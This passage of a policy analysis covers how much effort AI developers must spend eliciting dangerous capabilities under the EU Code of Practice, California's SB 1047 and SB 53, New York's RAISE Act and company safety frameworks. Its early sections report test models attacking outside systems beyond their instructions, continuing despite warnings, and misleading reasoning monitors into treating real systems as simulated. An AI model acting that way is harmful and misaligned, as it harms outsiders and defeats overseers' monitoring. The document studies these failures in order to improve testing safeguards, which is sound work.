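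These cases support the objection in two ways. First, Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so removing the safeguards did matter. Second, more elicitation gives models more opportunities to act against outsiders. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and an evaluator trying to match a well-funded attacker might make thousands of attempts. At AISI's rate of 10 in 122, a model would act against outsiders in about 1,600 of 20,000 runs. The real rate would probably differ, because AISI's exercise was unusually hard and some of its instructions were faulty.

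However, evaluators can remove a model's safeguards and still keep the barriers around it. A filter that blocks hacking commands lowers the model's score in a hacking test, but a sealed network need not lower it if the target and the necessary tools are inside the network. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Testing only the version with safeguards would be safer, but it would not show what someone could do after stealing the model or bypassing its filters.

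The Code's security conditions answer only part of the objection. Under Appendix 3.4, signatories are to consider the risks that greater access poses to "model security" and take appropriate security measures for the evaluations. External evaluators must have suitable information security, and Appendix 4.4 lists sandboxes (isolated computing environments) as protection against a model copying its own weights. These provisions mainly concern theft. AISI's models ran inside virtual machines, one of the Code's examples of a sandbox, and none tried to break out, because AISI had already given them internet access. The phrase "appropriate security measures" is broad enough to cover preventing harm to outsiders, but the Code would be clearer if it required evaluators to control which systems a model under test can reach.

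Evaluators have since adopted more specific rules. The conditions that Anthropic set in August 2026 for outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards include:

- no internet access by default, with a check of the configuration before every evaluation;
- confirmation that the task is solvable in principle;
- explicit instructions about which targets and actions are allowed;
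- live monitoring that ends a run if the model goes beyond them.

UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring, after which it could resume most testing.

Instructions alone are not enough to prevent attacks. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's worst case in a simulation, with a warning against attacking added to the model's notes on its earlier work. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Reading a model's reasoning afterwards is not a reliable safeguard either. Anthropic found that its monitors of this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. *Securing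 AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance of November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

Isolating a model can conflict with the duty to elicit its capabilities, because real attackers and many commercial products have internet access. Evaluators can copy the necessary software into the sandbox beforehand or allow connections only to approved sites. They can also simulate outside systems, but a model may notice the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour. If a test needs the open internet, Anthropic's conditions require the company and the evaluator to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its instructions.

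Stopping a run also affects the score. If a monitor had ended the nine runs in which Mythos 5 used means that weren't permitted, and AISI had counted them all as failures, the model's measured success rate could have been up to 21 percentage points too low. An evaluator should report stopped runs separately or repeat them, because the model might have gone on to solve the exercise by permitted means.

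## Measuring effort by time, staff and computing budgets

A requirement to test the right version of a model with full access doesn't specify how much work the evaluators must do. Measure 10.4 of the European Commission's second draft of the Code, from December 2024, was the fullest attempt to quantify this. For the most severe risks, developers would have committed to "roughly matching the elicitation efforts spent on their leading non-safety research projects". They could have reduced the effort in proportion for lower risks.

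Measure 10.4 based the effort required in safety tests on the effort a company makes for its own products. This would have countered the developer's incentive to stop early, and regulators would not have had to work out the right amount of effort themselves.

The draft also proposed two key performance indicators (KPIs) for tracking the measure. For the highest risk tiers, the engineering hours spent on elicitation were to reach 75% of the hours spent on the company's "largest internal non-safety project". For lower tiers, the target was 33%. The drafters called all their KPIs preliminary and asked for comments.

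### How many hours the targets required

Suppose a company's largest non-safety project takes 40,000 engineering hours (25 engineers working 1,600 hours each over a year), and the company runs ten evaluations for one risk. The draft did not make clear whether the target applied to each evaluation or to all ten together.

| Reading of the target | Highest risk tiers (75%) | Lower risk tiers (33%) |
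|---|---|---|
| All ten evaluations together | 30,000 hours | 13,200 hours |
| Each of the ten evaluations | 300,000 hours in total | 132,000 hours in total |

The KPI's wording favours the second reading, because it refers to an "average percentage" for the evaluations that a company uses as evidence, and an average needs several values. But 300,000 hours would occupy about 188 engineers for a year, and the drafters almost certainly did not want companies to put seven and a half times as much work into testing a risk as into their biggest project. The first reading, which would occupy about 19 engineers for a year, is more plausible.

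An average would also have been a poor guide to quality. The company could have met it by spending 291,000 hours on one evaluation and 1,000 on each of the other nine. If it had spent 30,000 hours on each of the ten, adding a useful eleventh that took only 2,000 would have lowered its average from 75% to about 69%, so it would have looked better without the extra evidence.

Measure 10.4 compared a company's elicitation effort with the elicitation effort in a project, whereas its KPIs compared it with the effort for the whole project. If 6,000 of a project's 40,000 hours went to prompts, tools and scaffolding, a company could have matched that work with about 6,000 hours of its own elicitation, but the KPI would have required 30,000. For a coding agent that consisted almost entirely of scaffolding, elicitation might have taken 36,000 of the 40,000 hours, and the KPI's 30,000 would have been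 too few to match it.

The KPI could be read as comparing shares of hours, which would bring it closer to the measure. Elicitation takes up 15% of the hours in the first example, and 75% of that share is 11.25%. A team that spent only 1,000 hours on its evaluations would then have needed about 113 hours of elicitation. This reading removes the mismatch but sets no minimum amount of work, and setting one was presumably the purpose of the KPI.

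The KPIs also left out computing power. A team could have worked 30,000 hours on a scaffold and then given the model too few tokens to use it well. The measure itself was broader, because it referred to "efforts" directly after a sentence that required adequate budgets for computing, staff and engineering.

### The choice of baseline

Brundage made the most detailed objection. He pointed out that a big company's largest non-safety project may be training its next frontier model, which can involve dozens or even hundreds of people. He concluded that companies would have to nearly double their engineering staff or cut their other work drastically. For the rest of the draft's rules on systemic risk, he thought a company with sound safety practices would need to add at most one programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer.

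Brundage's estimate depends on how the company is organised and on which reading of the target is right. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, 400 of whom work on the next model. If the target covers all evaluations together, the company needs the equivalent of 300 more engineers, an increase of 30%. Its staff would nearly double only if almost all of them worked on the next model. If the target applies to each of ten evaluations, the company needs 3,000 more engineers, and Brundage's estimate is far too low. Under either reading, the extra staffing is out of proportion to the other requirements, so his main point holds.

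A company could also have cut its target from 30,000 hours to 6,000 without changing anyone's work, by dividing the 40,000-hour project on paper into five projects of 8,000 hours each. It could also have relabelled part of the project as safety work, or counted the engineers who built its commercial scaffold as elicitation staff. Some of this relabelling would have been defensible, since a good scaffold is useful for both the product and the test.

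Brundage thought it wrong to divide safety projects from non-safety projects, because companies do and should blend the two. Laura Caroli drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise in *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase* (2025), published by the Washington think tank CSIS. She quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and argued that matching the effort should therefore be obvious for responsible companies. This doesn't quite follow, because two kinds of work can advance together without equal amounts of labour. Her argument supports the general commitment to match better than it supports the percentages, which she did not discuss.

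A different baseline would have prevented some of the gaming. Another KPI in the second draft set exploratory safety research at 10% of all research hours. Companies could not have gamed this baseline by splitting a project, because that does not change their total hours. But a share of total hours has little to do with how much work a particular test needs. The most relevant baseline would be the elicitation work on the most similar product. For example, effort on a hacking test could be compared with effort on the company's coding agent, but many companies would have no similar product for tests of biological weapons capabilities.

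Any baseline taken from a company's own work also gives different targets for equally dangerous models. If the target is 75% of the hours spent on a developer's largest project, a developer whose largest project takes 40,000 hours has a target of 30,000, while one whose largest project takes 4,000 has a target of 3,000, even if their models are equally good at hacking. The second developer might need fewer hours because it is more efficient or because it copied much of its rival's work.

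### Hours when AI does the engineering

Hours were a poor measure of elicitation effort even when people did most of the work. In Palisade's hacking contest, 17 hours of work matched the results of 500 hours. Under a target set in hours, a slower team gets more credit for the same result, and a company gets no credit for hiring skilled people.

The measure gets worse as AI writes more of the code. Suppose AI agents cut the elicitation work from 30,000 human hours to 3,000 and the large project from 40,000 to 20,000. The company's ratio falls from 75% to 15%, even if its tests are as thorough as before. The ratio would stay the same only if automation sped up both kinds of work equally, and there is no reason to expect that. Elicitation for hacking tests is probably among the easier jobs to automate, because a program can try many prompts and scaffolds and score each result. The most effective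 method that Wei and colleagues tried, letting the model rewrite its own instructions, took very little human time.

During the consultation, Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* objected that a fixed percentage of engineering hours could lock in current approaches to risk assessment and give companies less reason to develop rigorous new techniques and tools to automate work such as red-teaming. Microsoft sent the paper to Germany's economics ministry on 10 February 2025, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's lobby register entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). Microsoft had an interest in lighter rules, but the objection is sound, because a company that automated its elicitation would have had to find other work for its engineers to meet the target.

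Counting the agents' hours as well would not help, because a thousand agents running for 30 hours would add 30,000 hours to the total. Computing power is a better unit for automated elicitation, but a company can waste that too, for example on runs in which the model keeps submitting the same answer.

### Why the drafters dropped the numbers

Other industry papers criticized the KPIs more generally. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* said they "set perverse incentives" and would distract from real model safety. A group of model providers argued in *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* that many of the draft's measures and KPIs could restrict emerging best practices and make the framework too complex. Neither paper explained what was wrong with the elicitation targets specifically, so Brundage and Microsoft gave stronger reasons for removing them.

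The drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft. According to the European Commission's text, they removed every KPI from the third draft in March 2025 and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final Code. They wrote that they had instead "sharpened" the commitments on reporting.

The European Commission's third draft gives two reasons for removing the elicitation key performance indicators (KPIs). Counting engineering hours seemed inappropriate for the size and organisational structure of many providers, and it "would not be sufficient either". The draft describes the KPIs on scientific rigour, exploratory research and the sharing of tools as vulnerable to "specification gaming", which means meeting a target's wording while defeating its purpose. The KPIs on sharing might also have created perverse incentives.

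The point about size is a good one, since a start-up with 20 engineers may have only one project, its model, and would have had to set aside the equivalent of 15 of them for elicitation. Several other KPIs in the second draft had lower targets for small companies, or none, but those on elicitation had no such exception. The drafters could have added one, but that would not have solved the problem for large companies, whose biggest projects also differ greatly in size.

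The second reason is true but weaker. Many hours of work do not guarantee good elicitation, but an indicator can still be useful if a very low figure gives an official a reason to look more closely. However, the drafters had set themselves a higher standard in the plan at the front of the second draft, where they promised to avoid unnecessary proxy metrics and to make KPIs robust against circumvention. Engineering hours are a proxy, and a company could have circumvented the target by redrawing its organisation chart.

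Along with the KPIs, the drafters deleted the commitment to match the effort spent on leading non-safety projects. This was the Code's only direct comparison between a company's effort on its products and its effort on safety tests. The drafters gave no reason for the deletion in their summary of changes. The summary mentions removing duplicate content and moving computing budgets to another measure, but that measure contains no comparison with commercial work. Most of the objections concerned the percentages, and the drafters could have removed those and kept the commitment.

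### The case for keeping a number

In the same post, Brundage also gave an argument for indicators. The second draft asked developers to work towards giving evaluators deeper access to their models, and he doubted that this would have much effect with "no KPIs and no clear incentive" to do more than the minimum. He preferred rewarding companies with lighter paperwork to setting a target. But the problem he described applies to any open-ended promise, including a promise of adequate resources.

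Effort figures could be useful if officials treated them as a reason to ask for an explanation instead of as a test of compliance. For example, a company could be required to report its hours, staff and computing costs for eliciting dangerous capabilities, alongside the same figures for its most similar product. If it had spent 6,000 hours on the scaffold for its coding agent and 200 on the scaffold for its hacking tests, an official could ask why. The test team may have reused the coding scaffold, in which case the company could show that it suits the hacking tasks. If the team had used a much simpler scaffold, the difference would be harder to justify.

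This would reduce the incentive to game the figures, because hitting a target would not by itself prove compliance. Some incentive would remain, since a company could still label hours in ways that made its testing look better. Comparing several figures would make this harder. For example, a company that reported 5,000 hours of elicitation but very little computing would face questions about how its engineers had spent that time.

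Companies would object to the burden and to revealing how much they invest in products. The burden is a weak objection for large developers, which normally have to track staff and computing costs anyway. Disclosure is a more serious objection, though officials could ask for broad ranges instead of exact figures. On balance, the drafters were right to drop the 75% and 33% targets but should have kept the comparison.

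### What remains in the final Code

Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's final Code covers evaluators' resources but sets no targets for them. It gives several examples, and some of its duties are more specific than others.

| Resource | What signatories must ensure | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Teams combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk | Which qualifications are enough, since those listed are only indicative |
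| Time | Enough to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse the tests competently | The length, with "at least 20 business days" as an example |
| Computing | An "adequate" budget, including for long runs, parallel runs and repeats | The amount |
| Staffing | "Adequate" staffing | The number of people and any standard of comparison |
| Engineering | "Adequate" support, including for fixing bugs and refusals that lower scores | The amount |

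**Expertise.** The indicative qualifications are a relevant PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a relevant field. The third draft was stricter, calling for several team members who each met at least one such criterion. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the drafters to delete the list for internal teams because many kinds of staff devise and run evaluations in a large company. Under the final wording, a team with none of these qualifications could still comply if it had the necessary skills. None of the qualifications specifically concerns elicitation, so a team of virologists and benchmark designers might be highly qualified by this list without including anyone who can build a good scaffold.

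**Time.** The 20-day figure first appeared in the third draft, which also removed the KPIs. That draft said 20 days "could" indicate that a team had enough time. The final Code is more definite and says at least 20 business days "is appropriate" for most risks and evaluation methods. This is an example, so a company that allows ten days is not automatically in breach, but it would need a good reason, such as rerunning an established test on a slightly changed model. Twenty days may be too few for a new method, because the time must suit the method's novelty as well as the risk. A trial of whether novices can learn laboratory techniques with a model's help could easily take longer.

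This is close to what Caroli had recommended. According to CSIS's commentary on the second draft, she wanted timelines to help companies work to a common schedule, not to be requirements that could trigger fines.

The 20-day figure does not specify a number of people. One evaluator working eight hours a day has 160 hours in 20 days, and a team of ten has 1,600. A company would need about 188 people to put in the earlier example's 30,000 hours in that time. The 20-day figure therefore replaces very little of what the KPIs required, although a team can build much of its scaffold before the period begins.

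The Code also does not specify when the evaluation period begins. The third draft required the time allowed to reflect how stable the model was and how closely its performance resembled that of the version the company would release, but the final text omits this. A company could give its evaluators an early checkpoint for 17 days and the finished model for three. It would still have to give them enough time for a competent test, but the Code's example would not help much in judging whether it had.

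**Computing.** Evaluators need enough computing power to run attempts in parallel, because each run can be long. Some of the runs in Anthropic's incidents took more than 30 hours. At 30 hours each, an evaluator running one attempt at a time, around the clock, would complete 22 in four weeks. Running ten in parallel would raise that to 220.

The word "adequate" doesn't specify an amount, but Appendix 3.2 provides part of a standard. The budget must at least allow elicitation that is state of the art and matches what the relevant attackers could do. A company could hardly call its budget adequate if it allowed only one attempt per task, because the Code expressly mentions repeats.

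The staffing provision is the least specific of the provisions. The Code requires adequate staffing without giving a number, a task or a point of comparison. A company that hires outside evaluators may rely on their own assurance that they have enough people. Evaluators are well placed to judge this, but one that wants the contract has a reason to give the assurance too readily.

The duty to provide engineering support is the most concrete, since an official can check whether anyone did the work. Suppose a model succeeds in 26 of 200 attempts, or 13%. The records show that it refused in 40 attempts and that a software bug ruined another 30. Without those 70 attempts, its success rate is 26 of 130, or 20%. A team with adequate support would fix the bug, overcome the refusals and rerun the 70 attempts. The earlier drafts covered only identifying such problems, and the final Code adds fixing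 them.

### How much time and computing evaluators get

Appendix 3.5 gives outside evaluators the same right to adequate time and resources. In its comments on the second draft, Microsoft objected that giving outsiders sufficient time, engineering support and computing went far beyond the "still-evolving norms" of early 2025, under which developers gave selected assessors access on strict conditions. The objection is also evidence, from a company that builds and sells these models, that evaluators often lacked such support.

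Palisade's team needed five weeks, or 25 business days, to reach a score of 92% with GPT-4o, even though the exercises already existed. The Code's example is 20 business days. An evaluator with that much time for a harder and less familiar test might well stop while scores were still rising. Better tools have probably made the work faster since then, but the tests have also become longer and more complicated.

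Developers mostly publish figures on how long the model worked, not how long the evaluators did. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of late 2025, Google DeepMind's entry on machine-learning research tasks mentions 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Both come to about 32 hours, so they look like two ways of dividing the same budget. The entry also lists 50 retries in tests of deceptive behaviour, and Anthropic's lists five attempts per question in a virology test. These numbers help a reader judge the runs, but they don't show how long engineers spent preparing them.

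By 2026, some evaluators were publishing more about their budgets. AISI disclosed its token limits, the number of runs per exercise and the average cost. The earlier estimate of about $3,550 to put one model through 71 hacking exercises is based on those figures. That is less than a company might pay one engineer for a week. For automated tests like these, the scarcer resource is probably skilled people with enough time to build the scaffold and read the records. The Code includes a figure for time only as an example and has none for staffing.

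## American bills and statutes, and promises that developers write themselves

Under the EU's Code, developers' elicitation must be state of the art, but California's statute on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, sets no level of effort. It requires each large developer to publish its own safety rules and penalises the developer for breaking them. Legislators in California and New York had first tried to specify more of the required effort in the law itself.

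### SB 1047 and abilities that appear only after modification

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its early versions focused on whether a model had a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. The April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) counted an ability as hazardous even if it appeared only after fine-tuning and other modifications "performed by third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities".

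Under this wording, a failed attempt by the developer's own staff would have proved little, because the standard was what motivated outside experts could elicit. The developer's safety protocol would have had to describe in detail how its testing incorporated such experts' modifications. The developer would therefore have had to hire some of these experts or explain how its own tests substituted for their work. The bill's definition of "posttraining modification" included further training, access to tools or data, removing safeguards and combining the model with other software. This definition covers most elicitation techniques but does not mention longer runs or repeated attempts.

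The bill did not limit the experts' budget, and with enough further training they could teach a weak model almost anything. One clause partly made up for this by treating an ability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a model covered by the bill. An ability would not have counted if the experts could have done as well by training a small, freely available model.

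The experts mattered most for a developer seeking to escape the bill's main duties. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, every developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. The April version made this decision optional and called a favourable result a "limited duty exemption". A developer claiming the exemption before training could not yet test the model, so it would have had to argue that the model would be weaker than one already known to be harmless. After training, it could try again with test results.

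The April version also treated an exemption as unreasonable if the developer had ignored a foreseeable weakness in its testing and this had led to a wrong result. A weakness was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or certain public bodies or testing organisations, had already identified it. Suppose a developer capped its hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens after a competitor had found that such a cap hid dangerous abilities. If the developer's model turned out to be dangerous, its exemption would have been unreasonable.

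The competitor did not need to have published its finding, so a developer could have lost its exemption over a weakness that only a rival knew about. This seems unfair, though the bill was more lenient about good-faith errors if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. The rule was still promising because the standard would have risen as the field advanced, without anyone having to amend the law.

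### How the California bill became weaker

The weakening began in spring. In March, the guidance that developers had to follow included practices "commonly or generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector". The April version removed the reference to those experts but kept the testing procedures of developers with comparable models. European drafters made a similar choice about a year later by relying on industry consensus in the Code's third draft.

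In June, amendments proposed in the State Assembly removed the exemption and the definition of hazardous capability, and with them the provisions on outside experts and known weaknesses. The replacement text, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), required a developer's protocol to describe how its testing "assesses the risks associated with post-training modifications". A tester still had to consider fine-tuning, tools and missing safeguards, but could perhaps have done so in a written argument instead of an experiment. The committee called the requirements "not onerous" and considered the risk assessments broadly in line with what developers already claimed to do. If those claims were true, the bill would mainly have made existing practice enforceable.

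The August amendments to SB 1047 changed the standard from "reasonable assurance", which requires tests that support a conclusion about the model, to "reasonable care", which concerns the developer's conduct. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. The amendments also let developers record their specific tests before release instead of naming them before training. This was sensible for elicitation, because a team can rarely design the best scaffold for a model it doesn't have yet.

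The version of the bill that the California Legislature passed listed factors for judging reasonable care, including the rigour of the developer's evaluation and whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similarly powerful models. A careless developer could have defended itself by pointing to careless competitors, although the factors were not conclusive. The testing procedure could also take safeguards into account "as appropriate". A developer might have relied on this wording to test only the version that refuses harmful requests, but it would still have had to explain what happens when someone removes the refusals, because the bill counted that as a modification.

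Developers also had to evaluate the risk from modified copies of the model. The June text included copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the training compute that puts a model in the EU's systemic-risk class. No evaluator would train a model at that scale for a test, so developers would have had to extrapolate from smaller experiments.

In August the drafters changed this clause, apparently by mistake, so that it covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out the cheap fine-tuning that ordinary attackers can afford. Calvin describes the $10 million figure as a protection for people who fine-tune someone else's model, so the drafters probably did not mean to excuse the original developer from testing for cheap modifications. The general duty to assess post-training modifications would have covered cheap ones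 anyway.

Under the final bill, weak elicitation alone would have carried little penalty, because the Attorney General could seek the main civil penalty only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security (quoted in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, 2026).

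### New York's RAISE Act, before and after its amendment

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York State Legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to "describe in detail the testing procedure" for judging whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The testing also had to address whether someone could increase the risk by modifying the model, running it with more computing power or combining it with other software.

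Each of these possibilities corresponds to a kind of elicitation. An evaluator would cover modification by trying fine-tuning and removing refusals, and other software by adding scaffolds and tools. The words on computing power filled a gap in SB 1047, since giving a model more time to work arguably does not modify it. A developer that had tested with only 2.5 million tokens would have had to explain how it knew what its model could do with 50 million.

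The Act did not say how many tokens, attempts or experts were enough, but it made weak testing easier to expose. According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, developers had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and keep the records for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. SB 1047 had contained almost the same rule.

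Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but the legislature then repealed and replaced the whole article. The new article resembles California's SB 53 in its use of published frameworks, though it requires more detail. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the new law gives a new state office the power to make rules. If that power covers the content of frameworks, the office could, without new legislation, require developers to describe how they elicit capabilities.

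### SB 53 and the duty to keep one's own promises

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, applies its framework rules to developers with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risk. According to the statutory text in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects, including how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

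Because the statute uses the word "approaches", the developer must describe its method, whatever that method is. The developer owes the effort it has promised, since the statute does not specify how hard the developer must try to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold.

| Text | Operative words | What a tester would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | Abilities that "would not manifest but for" outside experts' modifications | Involve experts who are trying to bring the ability out, or show that the tests replace them |
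| SB 1047, as passed | Testing that "takes reasonable care" and assesses "post-training modifications" | Explain how the tests deal with fine-tuning, tools and missing safeguards |
| RAISE, as passed | "Describe in detail the testing procedure" | Explain also how the tests deal with more computing power |
| SB 53 | Describe how the developer "approaches" capability thresholds | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
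| RAISE, as amended | A published framework, in more detail than California's | Mainly what the developer's framework promises |

SB 53 is stricter in one respect than SB 1047 would have been, because the state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework even if nobody is harmed. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million. That cap is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and the EU's maximum for the same company would be about fifteen times as much.

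The total penalty could rise if a court counted several violations. Suppose a framework promises fine-tuning in every evaluation and the developer leaves it out of ten. The maximum is $1 million if this is one violation and $10 million if it is ten. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI, notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

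### What the companies promised

METR found promises about elicitation in seven of the twelve company frameworks it compared in December 2025. The other five came from xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Naver and Magic. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's wording in the table comes from version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company has since published versions 3.0 and 3.1. The phrases are still useful drafting examples because they differ greatly in how easily an official could prove a breach.

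| Company | Promise, as of December 2025 | Could an official prove a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "At minimum", basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals | Yes, if the records show no such training |
| Anthropic | Testing models without safety mechanisms that could hide capabilities | Yes, from the version tested |
| OpenAI | "The highest-capability tier of system settings" | Yes, by comparing the test's settings with those available |
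| OpenAI | A "negligible rate of safety-based refusals" | Probably, although "negligible" has no number |
| OpenAI | "The best presently-available scaffolds" | Only with expert evidence that a better one was available |
| Anthropic | To "consider" gains from resources that a realistic attacker would have | Hardly, since a note of a meeting might be enough |
| Google DeepMind | To "seek to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding" | Hardly |
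| Amazon | "Maximal capability evaluations" to find the "outer bounds" of capabilities | Only if it ran no such evaluation, or one that was plainly weak |
| xAI | No promise on elicitation listed by METR | There is nothing to breach |

The promises that are easiest to verify tend to require little. A developer could satisfy the word "basic" in Anthropic's promise with a short training run that barely changed the model, yet that promise would still be more enforceable than Amazon's much more ambitious one. To show that Amazon had missed the outer bounds, someone would need a better result, and Amazon could reply that no one could have done better at the time.

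OpenAI writes that its evaluations "are intended to approximate" what the attacker in its threat model could extract, and it lists settings, refusals and scaffolds as the means. The wording is ambitious and detailed, but it opens weakly, because a lawyer could argue that the whole sentence states only an aim. The better reading is that only the result is an aim, since nobody can guarantee it, and that the listed means describe what the company will do. OpenAI also chooses the attacker, as signatories do under the Code.

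Anthropic told its evaluators to assume that someone might steal the model's weights, while OpenAI based its testing methods on the access it expected attackers to have. OpenAI gave fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it would release, so it could argue that it did not have to fine-tune a model when testing it if the model was available only through its own service. That argument depends on how well OpenAI protects the weights.

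Google DeepMind's sentence about scaffolding contains three hedges. The company would "seek to" provide "appropriate" scaffolding to make it "more likely" that the test also covered systems people would probably build with the model. An official could object if the company provided no scaffolding, but would struggle to object if the scaffolding was poor. Because the sentence is about expected products, the company also made no promise about matching attackers.

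xAI's framework contains a very precise promise on another subject. A system was acceptable for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry. Anyone with the records could check this. But the figure measures how often the system answers, so a model that refused every question would pass whatever it knew.

Promises about dates are easier to enforce than most promises about methods, because an official can find a missed deadline by checking a calendar. However, a test done on time can still be weak. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The company used calendar time because it had no way to measure the improvements precisely. Microsoft promised at least a preliminary assessment every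 six months, also to account for such improvements.

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as examples of its elicitation methods. But it also presumed a model safe if the model scored lower on open benchmarks than another company's model already shown to be below the danger threshold. A weak preliminary test would make that presumption easier to obtain, and G42 might then never carry out the elicitation it promised.

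A promise also has to be in the framework that SB 53 requires for the statute to make it enforceable. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, part of which follows the wording of SB 53 almost exactly. This suggests that Anthropic treats that document, and not its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the required framework. If so, breaking an elicitation promise that appears only in the policy would not breach the statutory framework. A company could therefore keep ambitious promises out of the enforceable document.

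### How well the promises hold up

SaferAI's study scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These are far below the 75% that one company earned for matching its elicitation to attackers' resources.

The scores measure companies' written promises, so a company with excellent evaluators but a vague framework would score badly. That limits the study as evidence about testing, but the written promises are what matter under SB 53. The study also finds that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. It concludes that the frameworks work better for companies' own planning than for holding them to account.

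A framework that combined the best promise any company had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This suggests that companies could promise much more than they do, though a single company might not be able to keep all of those promises at once.

Developers can also scale back their promises. In a study published in September 2026, Louis Zhu of the University of Oxford collected 43 versions of the frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or the strength of the obligation. Zhu then compared each change with the company's explanation of the revision.

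In their explanations, the companies clearly identified about 36% of material changes, mentioned another 34% without saying what had changed or in which direction, and left out 30%. Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

These figures cover commitments of every kind, so the rate for elicitation alone may differ. An AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows individually, and no other person coded them independently, so the percentages are less certain than their statistical margins suggest. Weakening a promise can be reasonable. A company might delete a promise to use a particular scaffold because a better scaffold has replaced it. Readers can judge whether a deletion is reasonable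 only if they know about it.

If a company changed "we will fine-tune the model" to "we may fine-tune the model", it could skip the work without breaking its framework. Zhu counts such a change as material. He also counts removing an item from a list that begins with "including" as material, but treats a list that begins with "for example" as illustrative. By that rule, OpenAI would make a material change if it dropped the best available scaffolds from its promise, but not if it deleted its example about fine-tuning, because the underlying commitment would stay the same.

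SB 53 requires a company that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not require a list of the changes. A company that dropped fine-tuning from its evaluations might write only that it had "updated its evaluation methods in light of recent research". Readers could find the omission by comparing the two versions if the old one was still available. Zhu found that three earlier texts of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework had disappeared from the company's portal.

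Companies can explain their policy changes better without much effort. Since version 2.2, Anthropic has published marked-up copies of its Responsible Scaling Policy showing every textual change. The revision from 3.0 to 3.1 contained 61 commitments, and the marked-up copy showed all five material changes. The company's other explanations omitted two of these changes or described them only vaguely. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

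### Why a developer may promise less

Suppose one developer promises to give its model ten attempts at each task in its hacking tests, and does so. A second developer promises fifty but runs short of time and gives forty. If a model has a 2% chance of success per attempt, its expected score is 18% on the first developer's test and 55% on the second's. Only the second developer has broken its framework, even though its test is much better.

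The second developer's lawyers would probably advise it to promise "an appropriate number of attempts" next time. Its engineers could then do the same work with almost no risk of a penalty. SB 53 therefore makes precise promises more valuable to the public, but it also makes them riskier for companies, which gives companies a clear incentive to be vague. Some of the revisions in Zhu's study came before the statute, so his results do not show that the statute has caused companies to weaken their frameworks.

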